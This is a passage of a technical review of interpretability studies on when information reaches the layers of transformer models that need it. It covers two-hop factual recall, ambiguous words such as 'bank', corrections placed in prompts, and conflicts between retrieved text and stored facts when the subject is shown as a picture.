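Both explanations predict the repair, so a better test would show whether the copied vector contains the bridge, which the model then uses for a new lookup, or the answer itself. This test requires two prompts in which the same bridge leads to different answers.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Ouro, a model family that passes each token through the same stack of layers four times. The prompts described who holds which box and what colour each box contains, and asked "What color is in Bob's box?" After the first loop, the two models tested answered nearly every one-step question correctly but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-step ones.

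Mu and Wang then took the attention queries that the last token produces in the third loop and inserted them into the first loop, at the same layers. Every loop uses the same weights, so they could set the procedure in advance without searching for a pair of layers. Among questions that the model got wrong after one loop and right after three, this corrected the answers to 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing among four colours.

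To find out what the queries carry, they inserted queries from a second prompt in which Bob holds a different box and the boxes contain different colours. The model should output the second prompt's colour if the queries carry an answer, or look up that prompt's box among the original facts if they carry the bridge. It looked up the box in 45% and 48% of cases and gave the second prompt's colour in only 13% and 8%. In the larger model, another 35% of the outputs followed the position of a line in the prompt, so the queries carry more than the identity of a box.

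The timing account predicts this result, but the result comes from an unusual kind of model and from facts given in the prompt. A similar transfer between layers barely helped two ordinary models. A variant of Llama 3 8B gained 1.7 points, and a small Qwen model gained at most 8.9, though those transfers spanned at most 16 layers, compared with 48 in the smaller Ouro model. On natural questions, only the larger Ouro model improved, by less than before, and the test with a second prompt no longer showed that the queries carried the bridge.

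Another way to test timing is to supply the correct bridge at successive layers and see when it stops helping. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, took the vector for a country from the neutral sentence "This is about" followed by the country's name, and used it to replace the vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked between layers 2 and 10 and failed in late layers. In the layers where it worked, it raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6% to 20–26% across the models tested. Writing the country's name into the question gave 22–34%. This is good evidence that a bridge can arrive too late, but it does not show how often that happens with bridges that models form by themselves.

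### A bridge that the upper layers can't use

A model can also compute the bridge early enough but in the wrong form. Shi taught models new facts through further training, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could then state the new facts almost every time, but they correctly answered two-step questions based on them, such as who is the head of state of that person's country, only about 30% of the time. The original models answered 51–54% correctly on the same chains with the old facts.

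In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at the bridge was still closer to the old country's vector than to the new one's in 62% of questions, even at the layer where the second hop finishes reading it. When Shi replaced this vector with the model's usual one for the new country, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the training method. Adding a training step that pulls the bridge toward the usual vector raised accuracy to 62–71% on the full set of questions, without adding layers. The second hop had therefore read the bridge in time but got the wrong country from it.

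Experiments on small models support the other sense of "too late", in which the bridge forms without delay but above the layers that store the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer models from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared inside two-hop examples. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples. If it hadn't, they always failed, although they had learned each fact separately and had formed the bridge by layer 5.

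The reason seems to be that the upper layers learn little from a fact on its own. The lower layers have already computed the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. A simple linear map from layer 5 to the top reproduced this step almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying the entities as vectors instead of words, and the model did substantially better on the questions it had failed. This is close to what Biran and colleagues suspected in large models, and it is easier to establish in a model whose entire training data is known.

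A correct answer, meanwhile, need not involve two steps at all. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied a one-layer model that simply adds up what each input token contributes to each possible answer. Applied to the Dallas question, its score for Austin would be

$$s(\text{Austin}) = W_{\text{Dallas},\,\text{Austin}} + W_{\text{state},\,\text{Austin}} + W_{\text{capital},\,\text{Austin}},$$

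where each $W$ is one token's contribution. Such a model has no later layer in which to run a second hop. After training on single facts alone, it fails on two-hop questions. Lin and colleagues added what they call an identity bridge, extra training examples whose input and correct output are the same bridge entity, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". These examples tie the name as an input to the same name as an output, and training then also raises the direct contribution of Dallas to Austin. For the simplest version of the task, with a large number of entities, Lin and colleagues proved that the model answers correctly with these examples and wrongly without them.

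Standard GPT-2 models behaved similarly. Their accuracy, like the one-layer model's, declined as each starting name appeared in more two-hop chains. Pretrained models may take the same shortcut. After these models were trained further on single facts, prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", made the right city more likely.

Ordinary pretraining probably supplies something like the identity examples for familiar names, since text constantly repeats those names. That would fit *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), in which models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

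### Stopping at Texas

Many wrong answers to two-hop questions are the bridge, meaning the answer to the first hop. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. It answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. Most of its wrong answers were the bridge, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich. In Shi's experiments, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the newly taught bridge.

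These errors may occur because the first step finishes late and its result then outscores the final answer. In a prompt such as "Dallas's state's capital is", the last token may draw heavily on the upper layers' representation at "state". The layers that would turn Texas into its capital have already run by then, so the transfer raises the score of "Texas" more than that of "Austin", and the model outputs the bridge, "Texas". A researcher could test this by reducing the score of "Texas" in the last few layers. If "Austin" then ranked first, the second lookup had succeeded but "Texas" had outscored its result. If an unrelated word ranked first, the lookup had probably never taken place.

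Zahedi and colleagues investigated only the questions that Gemma answered correctly, but their experiments show how long the bridge remains useful. They replaced one state with another inside a single vector $h$, using a direction $\hat d$ that the Jacobian lens supplies for each name:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat d_{\text{Texas}})\,\hat d_{\text{Texas}} + s\,|h\cdot \hat d_{\text{Texas}}|\,\hat d_{\text{California}}$$

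The second term removes the Texas component. The third adds a California component $s$ times as large, with $s = 4$ in these experiments. At the Dallas token, this swap reliably produced the new state's capital, about as often as copying the token's entire vector from a question about Oakland. Swapping the city's name instead of the state worked in only 65% of pairs, which suggests that later tokens read the state more than the city from this position.

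The effect ends at a layer that Zahedi and colleagues call the handoff. In simple questions about a country's capital, the handoff came between layers 21 and 22, and in the two-hop question it came slightly higher. Copying the city token's vector from the Oakland question worked only up to layer 24, while copying the last token's vector worked only from layer 25.

Swapping only the readable "Texas" at the last token rarely produced the new capital, so that token must also carry something else that determines the answer. The model uses the state at the city token, and the "Texas" at the last token appears to be largely a by-product.

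In the questions about US cities that Gemma answered correctly, the state was typically readable at the city token from layer 7, about 17 layers before the deadline. A state that formed there at layer 26 would be too late, but it is unknown whether this happens in the questions Gemma gets wrong. The deadline is much later than the one Shi found in Qwen. The methods may explain some of the difference, since Zahedi and colleagues copied vectors from a matching question and Shi copied them from a neutral sentence.

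Questions about cities outside the United States are a useful check on *Layer-Order Inversion*, because they show that the order in which words become readable is a poor guide to the order in which a model computes them. In 77% of these questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as it might if Gemma had memorised a link from city to capital. But replacing the country at the city token produced the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, which should not have happened if Gemma relied only on such a link.

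### From facts to rules

When a question relies on stored facts, the model can produce the first step's result too late for the layers that need it, although nobody has established what share of ordinary two-hop errors arises this way. But a rule such as "never mention Acme" doesn't require the model to recall the name, because the prompt supplies it, and even the last layer can still lower the name's score.

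A closer match would be a rule that identifies its target indirectly, such as "never mention our largest competitor", where the model first has to work out that the competitor is Acme. A researcher could compare how often the model breaks this rule with how often it breaks "never mention Acme", then supply the vector for Acme at successive layers, as Shi did with countries. None of these experiments tested either kind of rule.

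## Ambiguous words read before their meaning is settled

The prompt contains everything a model needs to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word or to follow a rule or correction, but not everything it needs to answer a two-step factual question. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the example "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank", followed by a question about whether he can make an ATM transaction. A model that answers yes has probably read "bank" as a financial institution, even though that token can attend to "fishing" earlier in the text.

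### A deadline for the word "bank"

Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model works out the right meaning, but too high in the network. The vector for "bank" mixes both senses in the lower layers, and the river sense prevails further up, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) recount in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. The question's tokens also attend to "bank" as they pass up through the layers, and if they do so while its vector is still mixed, they can pick up the association between banks and ATMs.

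Lepori and colleagues call this the race conditions hypothesis, after a type of programming error in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They propose that the question's tokens read the word within a critical window of layers, and that errors of this kind happen because the context has not settled the word's meaning within that window.

Suppose the vector for "bank" holds the river sense from layer $r$ upward, and $c$ is the last layer in which the question's tokens take anything from it. Layer $c$ reads what layer $c-1$ left behind, so the hypothesis predicts an error when

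$$r \ge c.$$

If the window closes at layer 21, a word whose meaning settles at layer 15 is in time, but one that settles at layer 24 is too late. Even if the window exists, it may not cause the errors. For example, the model might settle on the wrong sense by layer 12, well before the window closes.

Lepori and colleagues built three datasets, one on words with several senses, one that renames capital cities, and one on the gender of people in various professions. The questions come in pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$. Adding distractor sentences lowered accuracy.

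Distractors can lower accuracy without delaying any processing. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines what happens when an unrelated sentence about computers precedes "The capital of Germany is". The model still builds its representation of Germany as usual, but some attention heads attend to the unrelated sentence and take less from the question, which reduces their support for "Berlin". A drop in accuracy therefore can't show that information arrived late.

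### What happens around layer 20

Most of the evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Attention to the ambiguous word peaks in the middle layers, which suggests that information moves from that word to the question's tokens there. This is only weak evidence, because an attention head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer.

Lepori and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong. The two groups separated near layer 20. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if the word's representation had taken on the wrong sense much earlier and only began to affect the readout near that layer.

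Attention ablation provides causal evidence for the window. Blocking the model's access to the word had an effect in the lower layers but stopped having one about halfway up, apparently because the later tokens had already received the information they would use from it. This supports the claim that a deadline exists, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "bank" is settled too late when the model gets the answer wrong.

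### Moving the settled meaning down

To test that, Lepori and colleagues changed the word's vector. In cross-patching, they replace it with a vector from another prompt in which the word already has the right meaning. If the model then answers correctly, it could use the right meaning when processing the question's tokens, but that meaning hadn't been available to them. This doesn't show that the model would have worked out the meaning without the inserted vector.

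Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced for two-step questions, copies a vector the model computed in a later layer into an earlier one, such as the vector for "bank" from layer 25 into layer 10. If this corrects the answer, the result is easier to interpret than it was for two-step questions, where a vector copied from the last token could already contain the answer. The causal mask prevents "bank" from attending to a question that comes after it, so its vector can't contain the answer to that question.

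Ordinary back-patching changes two things at once. The question's tokens get the later version of the word sooner, and the word passes through layers 11 to 25 a second time. The extra processing might be what helps. Frozen back-patching rules this out by holding the copied vector fixed, so later tokens can read the settled meaning early but the word gets no additional computation. This version also improved accuracy, which suggests that the word had already received enough processing, but too late for the question's tokens to use the result.

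Almost any disturbance sometimes flips a wrong answer to a right one, especially when the only options are yes and no. Lepori and colleagues therefore also inserted random noise as a baseline, and the copied vectors did better. The gender questions are the weakest test, because accuracy on the subset used for patching was already 85% before any intervention.

Noise is a fairly lenient control. A vector for "bank" from an unrelated prompt would be stricter, since it would resemble the vectors the layers above normally receive but carry no information about the fishing trip. The frozen version also doesn't fully separate the effect of order from that of strength. It exposes the question's tokens to the river sense in more layers than usual, and repeated exposure could help even if some of that information had arrived in time. Still, this is better evidence for late arrival than the repairs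 of two-step questions.

Lepori and colleagues designed their prompts as a stress test, so their error rates don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. The results for Gemma-2-9B were broadly similar to those for the other two models tested, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-13B, but all three are small. The repairs also require knowing in advance which word to patch, and that information usually isn't available in a deployed system.

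### Other measurements of the window

Several groups have found a similar deadline without looking for race conditions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, studied four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. In one test, they stopped processing all earlier tokens at layer $k$ and let the current token continue to the top. If $X^l$ stands for the earlier tokens' vectors at layer $l$, then

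$$X^l = X^k \quad \text{for every } l > k.$$

On questions about capital cities, three 32-layer models did about as well as usual when the freeze on earlier tokens began around layer 15. Whatever the upper half of the layers normally adds to those tokens was unnecessary for this task. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found when they skipped upper layers at earlier tokens, though none of the tasks involved a system-prompt rule.

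Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models still answered "Rome" when the replacement was made in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when it was made lower down. Replacement stopped mattering at a later layer than freezing did, possibly because later tokens keep using the "Italy" vector after it has stopped improving. Replacing the vector would then do harm in layers where freezing it does not.

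The deadline also varied by task. When the answer was a phrase from a paragraph, Mistral-7B had to keep updating its representations of the earlier tokens until about layer 30 of 32. On simple arithmetic, replacing those representations with random vectors was harmless only in the top tenth of the layers.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) found that a model's first reading of an ambiguous phrase can influence how it handles the next sentence, and that changing the phrase's vectors only in the upper layers does not alter this influence. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and has to revise this at "ran". Models that have just read such a sentence are more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next one. To find the source of this influence, Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with vectors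 from a version of the sentence that has a comma after "hunted". This removed most of the influence on average, and almost all of it in the two largest models tested this way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, the replacement had no effect when it was made only in the upper half of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had to be limited to the upper quarter before it had no effect.

A comparison of models before and after training as assistants supports the same conclusion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In two model families, Laubrock swapped vectors between versions from different stages of training to see which tokens accounted for the difference in the versions' answers. From the middle layers upward, the difference came from the tokens after the text, not from the text's own tokens.

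Laubrock also found a failure that could be mistaken for one caused by information arriving too late. Several base models (models without assistant training) encoded whether a negated statement was true, and linear probes could read this almost perfectly, but the models didn't use it in their answers. Assistant training corrected those answers, and by the middle layers the correction was present in the tokens after the statement.

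One result goes against a general cutoff at the halfway point. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, short texts that name a person and ask for the name. They let the model read the name only within a range of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. Every range in the first half failed completely, while ranges in the second half worked, some almost always. The useful layers cluster around layer 20 and near the top.

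The model can copy a name as late as its last layers, because the name's tokens are available from the first layer. It has to settle the meaning of "bank" earlier, because turning that meaning into a yes or a no takes further steps. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. It also suggests that a literal rule such as "never mention Acme" may be able to affect the answer at later layers than a rule that requires interpretation.

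Early layers matter even in this copying task. He and colleagues prevented the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, while still allowing the token that produces the answer to do so. The model then often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two of the five prompt templates, it frequently named the wrong person or no one. Letting the other tokens attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 restored much of the accuracy on those two templates. So early processing of the name can determine what the model picks up later, and blocking it can cause an error even though the answer-producing token can still attend to the name.

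### Do ordinary ambiguous words settle in time?

Few studies directly follow up on word senses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured how far apart the two senses of a word are at each layer, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in the lowest 15 layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 near the top. The distance also peaked in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

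If the senses are clearest in the middle layers, most words may settle only at about the time later tokens read them, but the measurements can't establish this. Some of the sentences put the clue after the ambiguous word, as in "The bank of the river was muddy". The causal mask prevents "bank" from reading "river" there, so a difference at "bank" must come from the words before it or from its position. Scott and colleagues checked that reordering a sentence produces much smaller differences, but the problem remains for sentences with late clues. They also replaced the word's own vector and measured the next-token prediction, which doesn't test what the tokens of a later question read from the word.

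Mozer and colleagues report a 2025 conversation in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash advised a man with a fishing pole against wearing sandals at a river bank. When asked whether he would find an ATM at this bank, the model replied that this was highly likely. The researchers say that newer and more powerful models are much less susceptible to this mistake, but they regard it as evidence of a basic limitation of the transformer architecture and favour recurrent designs as a remedy.

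The conversation is weaker evidence for late arrival than the original example. The model had already written "river bank" in its first reply, so those words were available from the bottom layer when it processed the second question. It would still have needed some layers to connect "this bank" with them, but the river sense was no longer available only in the top layers. The model may instead have given the earlier text too little weight.

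### Corrections in the prompt

Of the three datasets in *Racing Thoughts*, the one with renamed capitals is most like a correction that a company puts in a prompt. The text gives a capital a new name, and the model has to answer with that name instead of the one it learned in training. If the model links the new name to the country only after the question's tokens have attended to the country, it may fall back on the old name.

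This case involves more competition than the fishing example. The old capital may be so familiar that the correction fails to override it despite arriving in time, which would be weak suppression. A repair by back-patching is consistent with either late arrival or weak suppression, so the dataset can't show how many failed corrections are late. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) does report signs of a delay in a related conflict between context and memory, where the subject appears in a picture.

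A correction can also fail because of where it appears in the text. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday", followed by a correction to Monday, and then asked them to complete a sentence confirming the day. A control prompt mentioned Thursday for a different event. Compared with the control, the outdated statement multiplied the odds of Thursday over Monday by about 1.8 to 10 in eight of the nine models. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered those odds.

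In six models, blocking the answer from attending to the outdated statement made no difference, but blocking all later tokens from attending to it removed the effect. The tokens in between, including those of the correction, had passed the old day to the answer. In the other three models, at least part of the effect came from the answer attending directly to the outdated statement.

Back-patching can't update the vector for "Thursday" because the correction comes later in the prompt. The causal mask hides the correction from "Thursday" in every layer, so no higher layer holds a corrected vector to copy down. Ding concludes that appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the outdated text.

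## Retrieved facts that lose to memory when the subject is a picture

Many AI products search for relevant documents before the model answers and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model facts newer than its training data. When a document contradicts the parametric answer, the one stored in the model's weights, retrieval only helps if the model follows the document. Paraselli and colleagues found that this can depend on whether the question presents its subject in words or in an image. If a retrieved text places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, many models are more likely to answer "Tokyo" when the question names the tower than when it shows a photograph.

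They attribute the difference to timing. A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors called image tokens, which pass through the same layers as the words of the prompt. On their account, the layers take longer to match a picture to a name than to process a written name, and by the time the match is made, the model has already recalled where the tower really stands.

### The same false fact about a name and a photograph

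Paraselli and colleagues assembled 37,970 pairs, each with a subject and a statement that contradicts a known fact about it. About half concern artworks, 16,230 concern buildings and 2,856 concern celebrities. The prompt contains the retrieved text, then the subject as either a name or a picture, and then a question. Because the text is false, the answer shows whether the model relied on the text or on its memory.

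A model might also ignore the text because it doesn't recognise the picture, or follow the text because it never learned the fact. So for each model, the researchers kept only pairs where it could name the subject from the picture and, without the false text, answer correctly whether the subject was given by name or by picture. That left 1,088 to 2,600 pairs per model, or 3% to 7%. These are probably the most famous subjects, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

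The table shows how often seven models gave the parametric answer to the three kinds of question with the largest gaps.

| Model | Country of a building: named | Pictured | Artist of an artwork: named | Pictured | Occupation of a celebrity: named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% | 83% | 6% | 37% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 3% | 13% | 7% | 12% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 35% | 4% | 52% | 26% | 61% |
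| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81% | 83% | 24% | 64% | 43% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35% | 56% | 15% | 24% | 14% | 22% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 99% | 26% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91% | 98% | 37% | 85% | 60% | 75% |

The largest gap, 81 points, was for Gemma-3-12B on the locations of 224 buildings. The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap on the same kind of question, and for artists it relied on memory slightly more when the question gave the name. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B is even larger and had a gap in all three columns. No model's gap exceeded about three points on celebrities' birth years.

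Three of the models gave the parametric answer for more than 80% of buildings even when the question named the building, which slow recognition of pictures can't explain. The prompt also instructed the models to use "the context information and your knowledge" without specifying which took priority, so a parametric answer doesn't violate the instruction. The difference between the results for names and pictures is more informative.

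### How a retrieved text suppresses a stored fact

When a question names the Eiffel Tower, MLPs in the lower and middle layers normally add stored facts about it to the vectors at the name's tokens. Attention at the end of the prompt then picks out the fact that the question asks for. Paraselli and colleagues propose that a contradicting text interferes with this process as follows:

1. In the early layers, the name's tokens attend to the retrieved text, where the same name appears next to "Tokyo".
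2. The information they take from it changes their vectors.
3. The MLPs above receive the changed vectors and add less of the stored fact.
4. The end of the prompt finds little support for "France" at the name and uses the location in the text.

When the subject is a photograph, the image tokens don't yet match the name in the text as they pass through the early layers, so the first step fails. The MLPs recall France as usual, and the model gives that stored answer.

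The researchers tested this on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In most of the experiments, they measured the model's preference as

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c),$$

where $y_p$ is the parametric answer and $y_c$ is the answer in the text. A positive value means that the model favours its memory.

In the first test, disabling the MLPs at the subject's tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time, moved the preference strongly toward the text when the subject was a picture. The effect was largest in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, and around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. It was much smaller when the subject was a name. This is expected if the text has already suppressed these MLPs, but they might also contribute less for names.

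Attention masking distinguishes the two explanations. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name's tokens to the retrieved text, from the bottom layer up to a chosen one, and left all other attention unchanged. The end of the prompt could still attend to "Tokyo" directly, yet the model's preference shifted sharply toward the memorized answer. When the researchers repeated the masking but replaced the MLP outputs at the name's tokens with those from the unmasked run, most of the shift disappeared. The retrieved text therefore works largely by changing these MLPs' outputs, which otherwise promote the stored fact for names too.

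When the subject was a picture, masking had little effect, and restoring the MLP outputs made little further difference. These results are consistent with late arrival, but they would also occur if the image tokens couldn't use the text in any layer.

Gemma-3-27B has no gap, so it should suppress the stored fact for pictures as well as names. Masking did move its preference toward memory for both, and disabling its MLPs had a much smaller effect than in the 12-billion-parameter model.

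### Starting with an identified picture

To test the timing directly, the researchers used back-patching. They ran the model on the picture without the conflicting text, saved the image tokens' vectors from a layer in the upper half, and inserted them into the first layer of a run that included the text. When the vectors came from late enough layers, the share of parametric answers fell close to the level for named subjects. Gemma reached that level with vectors from much lower layers than Ministral did.

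The vectors came from a run without the false text, so they can't contain "Tokyo", and the model has to take that answer from the text during the second run. The researchers always copied into the first layer and reported the result for every source layer in the upper half, so they did not pick the best pair of layers for each question.

But the choice of source also makes the experiment less direct. It shows that the model can use an identified picture if it has one from the start, but it doesn't show that the same vectors form too late when the false text is present. The second pass through the network may also help by itself, which a frozen patch like Lepori and colleagues' would test.

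Another possibility is that the early MLPs recall less from a late-layer vector because they normally receive a different kind of input. The model would then answer from the text because the patch damaged recall, with no suppression involved. Applying the same patch without the false text would show whether the model can still recall the fact. The patch didn't generally break the model, since answers that matched neither source stayed rare except with vectors from the last layer in Gemma and Qwen, or from around layer 30 upward in Ministral.

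### Too late, or in the wrong form?

The timing account builds on an earlier finding about recall without conflicting information. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 vision-language models' accuracy on factual questions about pictured subjects with the accuracy of their underlying language models when given the subjects' names. It used 1,000 questions per model and counted only subjects the model had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. LLaVA-MORE-8B scored 23% against 41% for its language model, and Pixtral-Large-124B scored 56% against 68%. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with both pictures and names.

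In three LLaVA-family models, linear probes could identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers, after the MLPs that recall facts about names. Venhoff and colleagues inserted the language model's outputs from those MLPs into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers that only the language model had got right, compared with 16% when the outputs were inserted at random positions. The inserted outputs may already contain the answer, so this result shows what was missing but not that lateness was the cause. Back-patching tests timing more directly because it adds no outside facts, but it corrected only 13%.

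In two of the models that Paraselli and colleagues studied, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the probes identified the pictured object with high accuracy from the earliest layers. The test used only 50 classes of object, which may be easier to tell apart than individual buildings. But the team's ablations also show early MLPs in Gemma promoting the stored fact about a pictured subject. Those layers must already have information that identifies the subject, so late identification can't be the whole explanation.

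Perhaps the early layers represent the picture in a form that the MLPs can use but that doesn't match the name in the retrieved text. In another experiment that supports this, Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the text with a picture, so that the text stated where "the entity pictured" is located. When the question showed the same picture, the models followed the text more often, and their reliance on memory fell toward the level for named subjects. Repeating a picture shouldn't help a model identify it any sooner, but the two copies can match from the first layer. A different photograph of the same subject helped less. When the question gave a name instead, the models relied on memory more than they had when the text also used the name.

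This can still count as late arrival if the picture's representation comes to match the name's only in higher layers. The remedy might then be training that aligns pictures with names in earlier layers, which would not require a new route from late layers to early ones. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that extensive training on images and text explains why the Qwen models lose so little recall.

Paraselli and colleagues asked their three models to write down the subject's name and then reason for a few sentences before answering. The gap between pictures and names remained in all three, so slow identification is probably not its only cause. The gap grew slightly in Qwen, from 24 to 27 points, and stayed at about 30 in Ministral, where use of memory fell by about 29 points for both names and pictures. In Gemma, the gap shrank from 27 to 16 points, almost entirely because the model relied on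 memory more for named subjects.

Written reasoning worked better in Venhoff and colleagues' test. With it, both Pixtral models recalled about as much from pictures as their language models did from names. But written reasoning may help a model find a stored fact without helping it suppress one. The image tokens remain in the prompt, and if the MLPs have already added the stored fact to them, the answer can still use that fact.

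### When everything is text

For named subjects, the retrieved text can act in time, so other factors must explain why models sometimes don't follow it. One is how well the model learned the fact in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions with a sentence that contradicted the expected answer. When the models saw only the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, those figures fell to 85% and 84%. In that second condition, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence for 95% of obscure subjects but only 71% of popular ones.

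Instructions had an even larger effect. In another test on 100 of the questions, all five models followed the sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it 6% to 71% of the time.

An instruction to rely on memory doesn't always work, though. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that GPT-5.2, when told to rely on memory, answered 89% of questions correctly if the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, but only 34% if a plausible passage contradicted it and 72% if the passage was implausible. The study used whole passages instead of single sentences, which may account for some of the difference from Jeripity Venkata's results.

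Small changes in wording can determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the prompt then asked "What is the capital of Poland?", but did so 95% of the time when it had to complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The false statement came first in both prompts, so its tokens had the same vectors in every layer. The later tokens used those vectors differently, which makes a difference in strength a more likely explanation than a delay.

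With the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues could clearly separate the two answers only in the second half of the layers. This doesn't contradict the early suppression that Paraselli and colleagues found, because the computation that determines which source a model uses can happen long before the answer becomes readable. Given the effect of instructions, telling the models to answer only from the retrieved text might have narrowed the gap between names and pictures in their experiments.

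### A drug warning

Suppose a user photographs a packet of tablets and asks whether they are safe to take during pregnancy. The model learned in training that they are safe, but the system retrieves a recent warning that they are not. The warning names the drug, while the question shows a picture of it. This is the combination in which most of the models relied most on memory.

The outdated answer may also be well established in the model's memory. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that all eight models it tested had memorised outdated medical knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models have learned recent guidelines less well than older ones, possibly because their training data mentions the older ones more often.

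Many warnings add to what a model knows without contradicting it. The model can correctly recall what a drug treats and still mention a new side effect, so it may not have to suppress any stored fact. He and colleagues' copying experiments suggest that the end of the prompt might take the warning directly from the text even in the upper layers, as long as the model has connected the drug's name with the picture by then. A warning that reverses a stored answer, as in the pregnancy example, is closer to the conflicts that Paraselli and colleagues tested.

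The order of the prompt also matters. In the experiments, the text came before the picture. If the photograph comes first, the causal mask stops its tokens from attending to the warning, so suppression at those tokens would be impossible however quickly the model recognised the packet. Only later tokens could apply the warning.

No published study appears to have tested a retrieved warning about a pictured medicine. Many studies address only the first step, recognising the medicine from an image. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, covers 91 studies, nine of which combine images with other information such as prescriptions.

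The closest tests of conflicting medical information use only text. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes 249 questions about drug doses among roughly 1,300 questions on six subjects. The six models tested kept their wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases where only the retrieved document was right, and adopted the document's error in 31% to 63% of cases where only their memory was right. The more confident a model was in its own answer, the less often it used the document. These results combine all six subjects, and a wrong dose is not the same as a warning. *HealthContradict* (2026) pairs each of 920 health questions with two documents that take opposite positions. *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?* reports that models often misjudge how certain a retrieved text is.

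When the subject is a named treatment, the greater danger may be that models trust the text too much. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) edited reports of medical trials to replace the treatment with something absurd or toxic, such as a toaster or heroin. Nine models mostly accepted the results and rarely expressed doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last layer began to consistently classify "toaster" as a real treatment after about six mentions.

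A system designer therefore can't infer from text-only tests how a model will handle a photograph. A better test would give the model the same warning with the drug either named or pictured, using only packets the model can identify. It should also place the warning before the photograph in some trials and after it in others. If the model fails only when the photograph comes first, the cause is more likely to be the causal mask than slow recognition.

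## Rankings that settle before the last layer, and answers that are reversed late

After the critical window closes, the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, still passes through the remaining layers. If those layers often change the answer, a rule that forms late could still affect it.

Researchers often say that a model commits to an answer at a certain layer, but they use the word in three senses. An answer is readable at a layer if a lens or a classifier can identify it there. It is stable from a layer upward if it keeps first place from there to the end. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) calls the earliest such layer the decision depth. If $a_l$ is the top-ranked answer at layer $l$ and $L$ is the last layer, the decision depth is

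$$d = \min\{\,l : a_m = a_L \text{ for every } m \ge l\,\}.$$

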